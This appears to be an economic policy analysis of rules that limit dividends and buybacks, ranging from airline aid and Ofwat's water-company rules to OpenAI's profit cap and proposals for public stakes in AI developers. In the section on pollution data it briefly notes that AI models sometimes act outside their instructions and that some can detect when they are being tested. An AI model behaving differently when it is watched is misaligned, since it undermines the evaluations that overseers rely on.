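Airlines for America, which signed the July letter, represents companies that have already been subject to such a ban. The CARES Act of March 2020 set aside $25 billion for passenger airlines to keep paying their staff. Airlines that took the money could not buy back listed shares or pay dividends until 30 September 2021. Two more rounds of aid brought the total to $54 billion and moved the end date to 30 September 2022.

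The condition was simple to check, and payouts resumed only after it expired. Southwest announced a dividend that December, and Delta restored its own in 2023. But the airlines lost so much money in 2020 that most would have stopped payouts anyway. The ban could have made a difference only later, after travel had recovered, when some airlines might have resumed payouts sooner without it.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, bars companies from spending the subsidy itself on dividends or buybacks. That rule alone is easy to get around, because a company that has saved $1 billion for a factory can build it with a $1 billion subsidy instead and give its savings to shareholders. The Commerce Department therefore asked applicants about their buyback plans for the next five years and favoured those that promised to limit buybacks.

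Intel accepted five years of limits on buybacks, with some exceptions, when its award of up to $7.86 billion became final in November 2024. The limits required little change, because Intel had bought back no shares since 2021 and was suspending its dividend. In August 2025 the government swapped Intel's remaining grants for a stake of about 10%, giving it a financial interest in future payouts.

### Which AI developers the rules would reach

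In mid-2025 the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. An AI model might count as critical equipment under the January order, but the secretary can identify only contractors that have made a payout. OpenAI and Anthropic pay no dividends, so the order's clauses on executive pay might matter more to them than its payout clause.

Section 815 might not cover these agreements. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were "other transactions", a flexible kind of agreement often used for prototypes and exempt from most procurement rules. Section 813 of the Senate bill covers a "contract or other agreement", whereas the ban in Section 815 covers only "a contract for the procurement of goods or services". This difference suggests that the ban excludes other transactions.

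Mayer Brown notes that the ban also does not cover subcontractors unless they hold contracts of their own. An AI developer could therefore avoid it by selling its model to the department through a cloud company or a software contractor. Anthropic has supplied Claude to defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon since 2024.

On its plain wording, the ban applies to a parent company only if the parent signs the contract. If a Google subsidiary signs, that subsidiary may not buy Alphabet's shares or pay dividends to Alphabet, but Alphabet could still pay its own shareholders with money from its other businesses. The department might interpret the ban more broadly in its regulations, but the text gives little support for that.

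| Developer | Defence work | What Section 815 would stop under a new procurement contract |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 agreement through a subsidiary; a deal in February 2026 for classified networks | Dividends from the subsidiary to OpenAI, if the subsidiary signs |
| Anthropic | 2025 agreement; the department designated it a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and Anthropic sued | Its own dividends and buybacks, if it signs itself; it plans no dividends |
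| Google DeepMind | 2025 agreement and part of a cloud contract, both through Google subsidiaries | The subsidiary's dividends to its parent and purchases of Alphabet shares |
| xAI | 2025 agreement; its parent SpaceX launches military satellites | All of SpaceX's dividends and buybacks, if SpaceX signs a new launch contract itself |
| Microsoft | Part of the same cloud contract, signed by the parent | All of its dividends and buybacks, if the parent signs again |
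| Meta | Headsets for soldiers, with the defence company Anduril | Nothing, if it works only as a subcontractor |

Microsoft could avoid the ban by having a subsidiary sign the next contract. SpaceX would find that harder if the contract required it to commit its own rockets and launch sites. Whether the ban applied to a company would therefore depend partly on its corporate structure, which is unrelated to how carefully it develops AI.

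### When a company would give up the contract

A company can also refuse the contract. Suppose Larkfield pays its shareholders $10 million a year, and the department offers it a contract worth $2 million a year, of which $200,000 is profit. If Larkfield signs, it has to keep the $10 million. Its shareholders still own that money, but if they expect managers to waste 5 cents of every dollar kept, the ban costs them $500,000 a year. That is more than the contract's profit, so Larkfield should turn it down.

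The break-even point is:

loss per dollar kept = yearly profit on the contract ÷ yearly payouts held back

For Larkfield this is 2 cents. If shareholders expect to lose more than that on each dollar the company keeps, the contract isn't worth having.

Traditional contractors are in a very different position. From 2022 to 2024, Lockheed Martin, RTX and General Dynamics had federal contracts worth about $316 billion and spent nearly $37 billion on buybacks, according to *Tell the Senate*, an Action Network petition supporting Section 815. The table assumes a 10% profit margin for every company. It also assumes that Microsoft wins every order under the cloud contract it shares with Amazon, Google and Oracle. That contract has a ceiling of $9 billion over about five and a half years.

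| | Contract revenue a year | Profit at 10% | Payouts held back a year | Break-even loss per dollar kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | $2m | $0.2m | $10m | 2 cents |
| Lockheed Martin, RTX and General Dynamics | $105bn | $10.5bn | $12.3bn (buybacks only) | 85 cents |
| Microsoft | $1.6bn | $0.16bn | $42.5bn | 0.4 cents |

The three weapons makers would accept almost any payout ban rather than lose their main customer. Including their dividends would lower the 85 cents but leave it far above Microsoft's figure. Even with a 40% margin, Microsoft's break-even would be only about 1.5 cents. The real figure is higher because Microsoft sells other products to the department and defence work can lead to other business. But without a waiver or a subsidiary to sign the contract in its place, Microsoft would have a strong financial reason to stop selling to the department.

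OpenAI and Anthropic have no such reason yet, and the ban would put more pressure on them if they came to depend on defence work before they began making payouts. Even then, the waiver in Section 815 would encourage spending that a government worried about AI safety would not want. It rewards investment in the "capacity or capability" of a contractor's defence business, so a developer could earn the right to pay dividends by building more powerful military AI.

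## Water companies in England and Wales: dividends tied to performance

Water companies in England and Wales invest heavily in pipes and treatment works. A company that neglects its sewers harms the public by polluting rivers and beaches, much as a careless AI developer could injure people who never used its product. A water company also has a monopoly in its area, so its customers can't leave if it pays dividends instead of mending pipes. Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator, sets each company's prices for five years at a time and uses the company's licence to limit its payouts.

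### The two licence rules

Ofwat's *Decision under sections 13 and 12A of the Water Industry Act 1991* (2023) tightened two rules. The first, in force since 17 May 2023, lets a company pay dividends only under a policy that its board has approved and that follows these principles:

- Dividends must not impair the company's ability to finance its regulated business, given its investment needs and its long-term financial resilience.
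- They must take account of service to customers and the environment over time.
- They must reward efficiency and effective management of risk.

The rule contains no formula. Ofwat judges performance "in the round" and does not expect a company to meet every target before it pays dividends. The company's board makes the decision, and Ofwat investigates afterwards if it disagrees. The rule also covers dividends on preference shares, because a company could otherwise issue more of those shares and pay its owners through them.

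The second rule is the "cash lock-up", which depends on credit ratings. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, BBB+, BBB and BBB− are the lowest three steps of "investment grade", and many large lenders avoid anything below them. Ofwat raised the trigger by about one step from April 2025:

| Company's lowest rating | Before April 2025 | Since April 2025 |
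|---|---|---|
| BBB, stable outlook | No lock-up | No lock-up |
| BBB, negative outlook | No lock-up | Lock-up after three months, unless Ofwat decides otherwise |
| BBB−, stable outlook | No lock-up | Immediate lock-up |
| BBB−, negative outlook, or anything lower | Immediate lock-up | Immediate lock-up |

During a lock-up, the company needs Ofwat's approval to transfer, lease, license or lend anything of value to another company in its group, with limited exceptions. So the rule covers many loans and fees within the group as well as dividends. Unlike a bank's capital buffer, the lock-up has no sliding scale.

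Ofwat chose to act earlier partly because borrowers rated one step above the bottom of investment grade default about half as often as those on the bottom step. Southern Water had also made payouts while rated BBB with a negative outlook, which the old trigger allowed. Companies objected that Ofwat was delegating its job to rating agencies, whose duty is to lenders. Ofwat replied that the ratings were at least independent of the companies, and added the three-month period to let a company argue that an agency had misjudged it.

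### What Thames Water paid

Thames Water, the largest of the companies, serves about 16 million people. Its parent group, Kemble, relied on money from Thames to pay its own debts. When Ofwat announced the new rules, the rating agency Fitch downgraded Kemble. Utility Week quotes Fitch as saying the change would "increase the vulnerability of Kemble and its creditors".

In October 2023, five months after the dividend rule took effect, Thames paid £37.5 million to its holding company. In March 2024 it declared another £158.3 million. Ofwat (2024) accepted £27.1 million of this, which was for payments the holding company made to Thames's pension schemes. The other £131.3 million was tax losses, which Thames could have used to reduce its own tax on future profits but gave to other Kemble companies.

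The largest of the payouts, the transfer of tax losses, involved no cash, but Ofwat still treated it as an "extraction of value". A rule limited to cash would not have covered it.

Thames argued that the payments were necessary to keep its access to debt markets, according to ITV News' *Thames Water fined for 'unjustified' dividend payments to shareholders* (2024). The argument has some logic, because lenders may hesitate to lend to a company whose parent is defaulting. But Kemble, the parent, defaulted in April 2024 anyway. That month a rating agency downgraded Thames, which put it into lock-up under the old trigger. Thames has needed Ofwat's approval for any dividend since.

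### The penalty, and how much of it Thames has paid

In December 2024 Ofwat announced its provisional finding that both payouts had broken Condition P30, the dividend rule in Thames's licence. It was the first time Ofwat had enforced the rule. The Water Report's *Thames spared enforcement but is hit with £18m fine for dividend payments* (2024) explains that Ofwat started from a fine of 1% of relevant turnover and reduced it to 0.75% because the rule was new. The reduction saved Thames about £6 million.

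Ofwat confirmed the £18.2 million dividend fine on 28 May 2025. It also fined Thames £104.5 million for failures in its sewage operations, for a total of £122.7 million. In the dividend case, Ofwat faulted how the board had made its decisions. Peters & Peters' *Thames Water fined nearly £123 million for breach of licence conditions* (2025) quotes Ofwat's finding that the board's "primary focus" had remained on its shareholders. The board had also failed to consider performance problems that Ofwat had already raised. Thames maintained that it had considered its legal and regulatory obligations, according to the BBC's *Thames Water fined £122.7m in biggest ever penalty*.

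The full amount was due by 20 August 2025, but Thames applied for more time. Ofwat (2025) agreed to take 20% by the end of September and the rest after one of three events, whichever comes first:

- 30 days after a restructuring that improves Thames's cash position
- 30 days after Thames leaves special administration, the insolvency process that keeps water flowing, if it enters it
- 31 March 2030

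Lord Katz, a government whip, confirmed in a letter to Baroness Blower on 13 November 2025 that Thames had paid the first £24.5 million (Katz, 2025). About £3.6 million of that was for the dividends.

The £18.2 million fine is about 11% of the £168.8 million that Ofwat found unjustified. Ofwat is also adjusting Thames's future prices so that customers don't pay for the lost tax benefit. Both measures take money from Thames, and neither makes Kemble return what it received. If a parent expects its subsidiary to fail, fining the subsidiary does little to deter the parent, because creditors will bear most of the cost. Delaware law, by comparison, makes directors personally liable for unlawful payouts.

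The Thames penalties go to the Treasury instead of paying for repairs. Ofwat later took a different approach with South East Water, which had broken the requirement to hold two investment-grade ratings and had repeatedly left customers without water. In July 2026 the company agreed to a £30.5 million package in place of a proposed £22.5 million fine, according to its *Ofwat undertakings*. The package includes £13 million to make its supplies more reliable.

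### Thames in late 2026

Thames Water is still trying to avoid special administration. It reports that its net debt was £18.5 billion in March 2026, up from £16.8 billion a year earlier. Its gearing, or debt as a share of the regulated value of its assets, rose from 84% to 86%. In the autumn its main lenders provided another £2.4 billion, enough to keep it running until autumn 2027. LBC's *Thames Water unveils proposals to push back debts due amid rescue deal* reports that the company also wants to postpone more than £12 billion of repayments from March 2027 to March 2028. Parke's *Thames Water warns High Court it will 'most likely' plunge into administration* reports that creditors will vote on the delay on 17 December and that, if they agree, Thames expects to seek a judge's approval on 13 January.

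London & Valley Water, a group of more than 100 Thames Water creditors, submitted its final rescue plan for the company at the start of December. LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing* reports that the creditors would invest £3.5 billion of equity, provide more than £6.5 billion of new debt and write off £6.4 billion of what Thames owes them. They would take no dividends during a turnaround lasting almost a decade. In return for a £1.47 billion fund to fix Thames's problems, they want relief from some performance penalties.

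Ofwat is reviewing the plan. A committee of MPs had called in September for the government to reject the group's takeover, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised laws to make public ownership of failing water companies easier. If Ofwat accepts the plan, Thames will have a much stricter dividend limit than the 2023 rule imposed, because its new owners offered one to win approval.

### What changed across the industry

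| | Before the dividend rule | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends | £1.4bn in 2022–23 | £1bn in 2023–24; nine companies declared none for 2024–25 |
| Companies whose finances worried Ofwat | 8 of 17 in its 2022 report | 10 of 16 for 2023–24; 9 of 16 for 2024–25 |
| Spending to improve or expand services | The 2020–25 programme | Plans for 2025–30 proposed about three times as much |

Dividends fell by almost a third in the first year. In its November 2024 statement, Ofwat attributed the drop to "a range of reasons" and also pointed to a clearer link between dividends and performance. The rule may well have contributed, but it applied to every company at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. By then, three of the companies were also in lock-up because of their ratings, and others had to conserve cash for the larger investment programme. Ofwat's *New bonus rule blocks £4m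 in first year of operation* reports that some of the nine companies that declared no dividend did so for financial resilience and growth.

The industry's finances have not clearly improved. The Water Report's *Ten out of 16 companies cause Ofwat financial resilience concern* shows more companies in difficulty in the first year under the rule than in Ofwat's 2022 report, and the number has fallen only slightly since. However, 12 of the 16 companies had at least one credit rating of BBB+ or its equivalent in March 2025, comfortably above the lock-up trigger.

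Lower dividends can explain very little of the rise in investment. In December 2024 Ofwat allowed the companies to spend £104 billion over five years, or about £21 billion a year. The £400 million fall in dividends would pay for 2% of that annual spending. Paying no dividends at all would have saved £1.4 billion, enough to cover 7%. Most of the new money comes from customers and lenders. A typical Thames Water bill rose from £488 to £639 in April 2025.

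Service has improved in some areas, but pollution remains serious. The Environment Agency's *Regulators publish first joint report on water industry performance* counts 2,991 pollution incidents across England and Wales in 2025, 84 of them serious. The English companies together earned 16 of a possible 36 stars for environmental performance, fewer than the year before. Sewer flooding inside homes and businesses has fallen by 43% in recent years, but Ofwat also rewards or penalises companies for their record on flooding by adjusting the prices they can charge. These results don't show whether the dividend rule has improved service, partly because sewers take years to repair.

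### The complaint that the rule came too late

Thames Water paid billions in dividends over many years, and critics said it should have invested the money instead. Ofwat's account of the industry partly supports this criticism. Many of the weakest financial structures date from before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies borrowed more and passed the proceeds to their owners as large dividends or loans. A rule made in 2023 cannot recover that money or cancel the debt.

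Ofwat replies that it warned investors at the time that they were taking the risk, and that it tightened its rules in stages. It began adding lock-ups to licences in 2007 and monitored companies' finances more closely from 2016. It also lacked the power to do more, because it generally needed a company's consent to change its licence. Wessex Water refused the changes that every other company accepted in 2020. The Environment Act 2021 removed the need for consent, according to the UK government's *Government supports new Ofwat powers to tackle water company dividends*.

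The point about legal powers is a good defence of Ofwat, though it moves the blame to Parliament. The warning to investors is a weaker defence. Investors did lose money, but customers also had years of poor service, as Ofwat acknowledges in the same document. Ofwat's experience strengthens the case for setting any limits on AI developers' payouts before those payouts begin, because once a company has spent a decade borrowing to pay shareholders, a licence condition would threaten its lenders as well as its owners.

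### The complaint that it deters investors

Companies more often complained that the rules would discourage people from buying water shares. A critic told Utility Week that if investors might miss a dividend in some years, they will "price that added risk in", and customers will pay for it. In a study commissioned by seven water companies, the accountancy firm KPMG added that regular dividends discipline managers who might otherwise waste the money.

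Ofwat answered that the lock-up affects only companies with weak finances, and that well-run companies can still pay dividends. It expected long-term investors to prefer companies that could survive a shock. It also said that since it first suggested the changes in 2021, the listed water companies had traded at or above their usual premium to the regulated value of their assets. On waste, it said that companies with so much necessary work to do were unlikely to run out of worthwhile projects.

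The share prices are poor evidence, because the listed companies are among the strongest and the rules were unlikely to restrict them much. Investment is more informative. The Water Report puts new equity at nearly £5 billion over 2020–25, with another £1.4 billion received or committed since March 2025. So investors have not abandoned the industry, although some of that money predates the rules. The 2020–25 total also averages only about £1 billion a year, roughly what the companies paid in dividends in 2023–24.

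Neither side has measured how much extra return investors now demand for the added risk. That increase could matter more for AI developers than for water companies. Ofwat sets water prices so that an efficient company can earn a reasonable return, and the companies' customers cannot leave. An AI developer that depends on selling shares has no such protection, so a higher cost of equity could slow it down, which some governments might welcome.

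### What pollution and leakage data provide

Southern Water's *Response to Ofwat's Financial Resilience Licence Modifications Decision* (2023) accepted that dividends should take account of "objectively measured performance". Ofwat can draw on years of such measurements when it judges a company's dividends. The regulators define a pollution incident and grade its seriousness in the same way for every company. They can also adjust for size by counting incidents per 10,000 kilometres of sewer. A board that ignores a bad record can't easily claim it didn't know about it, which helped Ofwat fault Thames's reasoning.

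An AI regulator would need similar definitions, and it would also need to measure events that happen often enough to compare companies. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 5% chance. The first has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster and the second has about a 60% chance, so a ten-year record without one would do little to show which developer is safer. By contrast, a water regulator can tell two similar companies apart within a year if one has 100 pollution incidents and the other has 200.

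A regulator could instead count smaller failures, such as security breaches or cases in which a model acts outside its instructions. But a new model may be capable of harm that no earlier model could cause, whereas a sewer does the same job every year. A developer's good record with its old models would therefore be a less reliable guide to its next one than a water company's record is to next year's pollution.

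The data also have to be hard to manipulate. Most leaks are underground, so companies estimate leakage by subtracting customers' use from the amount pumped into the network. For example, a company might pump 1,000 million litres a day, record 500 million litres of use on its meters, and estimate that homes without meters use another 300 million, which leaves 200 million of leakage. If it raises its estimate for those homes by 10%, reported leakage falls to 170 million litres without any repairs. After an investigation into its leakage in 2018, Thames promised Ofwat that it would back its assurances with more detailed, externally audited evidence.

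In 2019 Ofwat found that Southern Water had deliberately misreported the performance of its sewage works. In some cases staff had sent wastewater away in tankers so that there was nothing to sample. In November 2026, more than three decades after privatisation, the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee was still asking for "sufficient verification of data supplied by companies" in *Reforming the water sector* (2026). AI developers also run or commission many of the tests of their own models, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

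Ofwat took 19 months after Thames Water's first payment to reach its final decision, even though it had better data than any AI regulator has. A regulator judging safety on weaker evidence would probably take longer, so it has good reason to require approval before a payout instead of penalising it afterwards.

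## OpenAI's profit cap and later plans to share AI companies' gains

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, but donations could not pay for the computing it wanted. In March 2019, years before it had any profits to distribute, it announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money but would limit their gains. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later rounds. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, which also controlled the subsidiary.

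Under another rule in the announcement, only directors with no financial stake in the subsidiary could vote on payouts to investors and employees. This was a private version of prior approval, with disinterested directors in place of a regulator.

### What a $10 million investor could receive

OpenAI's contracts with its investors were private, so the following example simplifies them. Investors put $1 billion into an AI company under a 100-fold cap. One of them supplies $10 million in return for 1% of whatever the company eventually pays out. That investor collects 1% of every payout until it has received $1 billion, which is 100 times its investment. After that, the nonprofit collects the 1%.

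| Company's value, all eventually paid out | 1% of it | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from this stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500m | $5m | $5m, half the investment | Nothing |
| $50bn | $500m | $500m, 50 times the investment | Nothing |
| $1tn | $10bn | $1bn, 100 times the investment | $9bn |

The cap makes no difference until the company has paid out $100 billion. The actual order of payment also favoured the largest investor. Semafor reported in January 2023 that under a planned deal, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment. After that, Microsoft would get 49%, the other investors together another 49%, and the nonprofit 2%, until the investors reached their caps.

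The cap did not restrict when OpenAI could pay investors. The company in the example could pay the full $1 billion in its fifth year or its thirtieth, and it never had to retain any equity to absorb losses. If anything, a fixed multiple encourages early payment, because a 100-fold return equals 151% a year over five years but only 26% a year over twenty.

The cap also did not limit how much risk the company took. Suppose the company is worth $50 billion and could rush out a new model, with a 60% chance of doubling its value and a 40% chance of losing everything. The investor's stake is worth $500 million if the company waits and an average of $600 million (60% of $1 billion) if it rushes, so the investor prefers that it rush, with or without a cap.

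The cap matters only when success would make the company worth more than $100 billion. If rushing offered a 40% chance of a $1 trillion company and a 60% chance of collapse, an uncapped investor would expect $4 billion on average and accept the gamble. A capped investor would expect $400 million and prefer to wait. This is useful because developers may take the most dangerous shortcuts when the potential gains are largest, but the cap helps only if investors influence the decision.

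### Why OpenAI removed the cap

Press reports in 2023 described a change that would let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap passes 600-fold within ten years. The increase reduces the advantage of getting paid early, but an investor whose stake starts below the cap and grows by less than 20% a year will never reach it.

New investors then pushed OpenAI to remove the cap entirely. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank could cut its 2025 investment by $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

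OpenAI gave two main reasons for dropping the cap. In December 2024 it wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, added that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not with many strong competitors.

Altman's argument is reasonable but incomplete. Competition should keep profits down and leave little above the cap for the nonprofit, but then the cap would also have cost investors little. Their insistence on removing it suggests they thought enormous gains were still possible, or at least disliked the complexity.

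The recapitalisation on 28 October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft received about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

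Applied to the company in the example, the exchange looks like this, leaving out the warrant:

| Company's value | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500m | Nothing | $130m |
| $50bn | Nothing | $13bn |
| $1tn | $900bn | $260bn |

The two arrangements break even at about $135 billion, but OpenAI's real break-even point was far higher because it had raised tens of billions of dollars more under separate caps. The Foundation gained if OpenAI became an ordinary success, but gave up most of its claim on the gains from the extreme success that the cap was designed for.

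That loss was one of the critics' main complaints. *Not For Private Gain*, an April 2025 open letter whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, opposed the restructuring. The critics also objected to a plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that plan in May but still abolished the cap.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives a different explanation of the problem. It borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that market pressure makes public companies abandon their social commitments. In their account, when a ruthless bidder offers a high price, each small shareholder sells, knowing that one refusal won't change the outcome. Boards anticipate this and become ruthless before a bidder appears.

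OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders, but the chapter argues that their missions remain exposed to "superstakeholders", such as employees and suppliers with large claims on future profits. OpenAI still had its profit cap when its nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, and Microsoft and the staff got him reinstated within days. The cap allowed returns of many times the money invested, so those groups still had a large financial stake in the company, and the disinterested directors could not run it without them.

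### What the attorneys general required

State attorneys general protect charitable assets, which gave two of them a say in the restructuring. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Their main conditions were:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
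- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the head of that committee, must have no seat on the company's board.
- The company must give advance notice of important changes to its governance.

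None of these conditions limits dividends or buybacks, and none restores the 2019 rule that only directors without a stake could vote on payouts. The safety condition might cover a payout so large that it left no money for security, but a board would normally treat a dividend as a business decision.

OpenAI would now pay dividends much as any other company does. The Foundation would receive about 26 cents of every dollar paid out, starting with the first, and less as OpenAI sells new shares to others. Under the old structure, investors had to reach their caps before the nonprofit received much.

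The attorneys general focused instead on who could stop a dangerous release. That is probably the better choice for safety, because that power works whether or not the company has profits. But it leaves private gain unlimited, and the people who exercise the power work for a foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI's share price.

### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues proposed a different kind of limit, in which an AI developer would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. The promise costs almost nothing when the company makes it, because such profits are very unlikely.

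The formula works like income tax:

amount owed = sum over all brackets of (rate for the bracket × profit that falls in it)

The brackets are fractions of world output, so they rise as the economy grows. The next table assumes world output of $100 trillion a year, a developer with $3 trillion of annual profit, and illustrative rates.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the bracket | Amount owed |
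|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $100bn | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $900bn | $9bn |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,000bn | $400bn |

The developer would owe $409 billion, or about 14% of its profit. Shareholders could keep the rest, so this is much less strict than a cap under which everything above a fixed sum goes to charity.

Alphabet's net income in the first half of 2026 already exceeded the lowest threshold in the table, though mostly because of gains on securities. A developer would need to decide before signing whether paper gains count toward the threshold.

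The clause has little effect on when a company pays its shareholders, because the company owes the money on its profit whether or not it distributes that profit. But the clause makes spending more attractive than reporting a profit. In the 20% bracket, an extra dollar of research costs shareholders only 80 cents, so a company could reduce what it owes by training more models.

The main weakness is enforcement. American courts generally don't enforce a bare promise to make a gift, so the company would have to sign a contract that gave it something in return, and someone outside the company would need the right to sue. The company could also move its profits to an affiliate that had not signed the contract. A business that earned several per cent of world output might have more money and influence than the governments whose courts would have to enforce the contract.

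OpenAI's experience suggests a more ordinary danger, that the parties will renegotiate. Its cap was a binding arrangement with a charity, but the charity also controlled the company and wanted it to keep raising money. The charity agreed to give up the cap before it had cost investors any money. A windfall clause would be safer if its beneficiary had no other interest in the company and could refuse to change it.

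### OpenAI's idea of a 5% public stake

Plans from 2026 would give the public shares in AI companies instead of limiting what other shareholders receive. Altman and his colleagues suggested one in which each major American developer, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, would put 5% of its equity into a government fund, Quartz reports, citing the *Financial Times*. It is unclear whether the other companies would agree, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

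At its listing price, 5% of Anthropic was worth about $75 billion, or roughly $220 for each American. But Anthropic pays no dividends, so to send people money, the government would have to sell some of the fund's shares or wait for a payout.

The plan is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. Alaska put its oil revenue into a wide range of investments, so its fund can pay residents even when oil companies do badly. A fund of AI shares would instead depend on a handful of companies.

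A 5% stake barely changes a company's own reasons to make payouts. Its other shareholders own 95% of the money whether the company keeps it or distributes it. Political pressure would change more, because a government that had promised its citizens cheques would want companies to start paying dividends. By contrast, every limit discussed so far in banking, defence and water restrains payouts.

### Senator Sanders's 50% stock tax

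Senator Bernie Sanders's draft *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would go much further. It covers companies with more than $200 million of yearly revenue from AI services, AI data centres, the chips used in them, or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to own half the company. A group like Alphabet would first have to separate its AI business from its other businesses within 90 days.

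If the tax applied to Larkfield, which has 10 million shares and $50 million of equity, the company would issue another 10 million shares to the Treasury. Its cash and equity would stay the same, but the value of each share would fall from $5 to $2.50, and the founder's stake would drop from 40% to 20%.

The tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law, and the bill doesn't limit dividends in the meantime. It does address buybacks. On the most natural reading, Larkfield would still owe 10 million new shares after buying back 2 million of its own, which would leave the Treasury with 56%. The existing owners would therefore do best by paying themselves a dividend before the tax arrived:

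| Before the tax, Larkfield... | Cash to existing owners | Value of the shares they keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | Nothing | $25m | $25m |
| buys back $10m of shares at $5 each | $10m | $17.8m | $27.8m |
| pays a $10m dividend | $10m | $20m | $30m |
| pays out all its cash as a dividend | $40m | $5m | $45m |

The last option leaves the Treasury with half of a company that has no cash. This is one of the few cases where a simple ban is clearly the right tool. Banning payouts from the day Congress takes up the bill until each company has issued its shares would prevent the problem.

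Once the tax is in place, the incentive reverses, because a company would have to give the Treasury one new share for every share it issued, including shares for employees. To raise $10 million, Larkfield would have to sell 5 million shares at $2 each and give the Treasury another 5 million. The earlier private owners' holdings would fall from $25 million to $20 million, a loss of 50 cents for every dollar raised.

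A board that expected to need money later would therefore keep its cash. It would also prefer to borrow, which adds debt but no equity to absorb losses. These effects would be strongest at the developers that rely most on selling shares.

### The votes that come with the shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage and vote the Treasury's shares. Its seven members would serve five-year terms, with no more than four from one party. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The commission would aim to promote public safety, workers' welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

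The commission would also put as many representatives on each company's board as its votes allowed. They could lawfully put the commission's goals ahead of profit, without fear of a lawsuit, when opposing a dividend or voting to delay a model. For a government that wants influence over both kinds of decision, these seats could be more useful than a cap on payouts.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the general vote. Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that this vote elects three directors, while Anthropic's trust, which has its own special class of shares, elects four.

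The bill requires companies to hand over shares in proportion from every class. Taken literally, this requirement would give the commission half of the founders' special votes and half of the trust's. The commission could then block any decision that needed a majority, but it could not pass one alone. The transfer would also weaken the trust, which Anthropic created to protect its mission. If the Treasury instead received only ordinary shares, it could not outvote the founders.

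The bill lets Congress spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments and services such as health care, provided this doesn't require the fund to sell its shares. Half of Anthropic at the listing price is worth $750 billion, and 5% of that is $37.5 billion a year. To provide that much through dividends, Anthropic would have to pay out $75 billion, since private shareholders would receive the other half. That is close to its yearly revenue in October 2026. Congress could spend less, but it would then have to explain to voters why they received so little from their half of the AI industry.

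### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a voluntary commitment that does not involve the government. In October 2026, the company committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The fund could give to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It may not use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

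*Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first 5% comes to about 847 million non-voting shares. They were worth about $70 billion at the listing price of $83. Founders and employees have made separate pledges, and *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* (Sultan and Shah) puts the total for public purposes at roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares.

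Citing TechCrunch, UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* gives $83 as the baseline, which puts the first step at $124.50. Later steps are harder to predict. By the time the share price has risen tenfold, the fund could hold about 41% of the company if each step adds half of the original $83, but only about 15% if each step is 50% above the last.

In either case the board can decline. The first 2% would be worth about $42 billion at $124.50 a share, and other shareholders would bear the cost through dilution. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, expects the real test of such companies to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". A decision on $42 billion would be one such test. OpenAI's original cap left less room for discretion because the excess went to the nonprofit automatically.

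The fund gives Anthropic almost no new reason to make or avoid payouts. If the company paid a $10 billion dividend, about $500 million would go to the fund. But Anthropic owns the fund outright, so it would control that money until the fund gave it away. The fund can also raise money by selling its shares to investors, which doesn't use the company's cash.

The fund would be poor financial protection for victims, because a disaster caused by one of Anthropic's models would also reduce the value of the fund's shares.

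### Would a government with shares still regulate?

A government that owns part of a company loses money when a safety rule lowers the company's value. If a new rule cut Anthropic's value by 10%, or $150 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $7.5 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose $75 billion.

But the government already has a large interest in these companies through tax. The federal government takes 21% of a company's taxable profits, so a 5% stake in what remains would raise its share to about 25%, and a 50% stake to about 60%. The smaller stake would therefore add little to the existing conflict of interest, although voters would notice a falling share price more than a dip in tax revenue.

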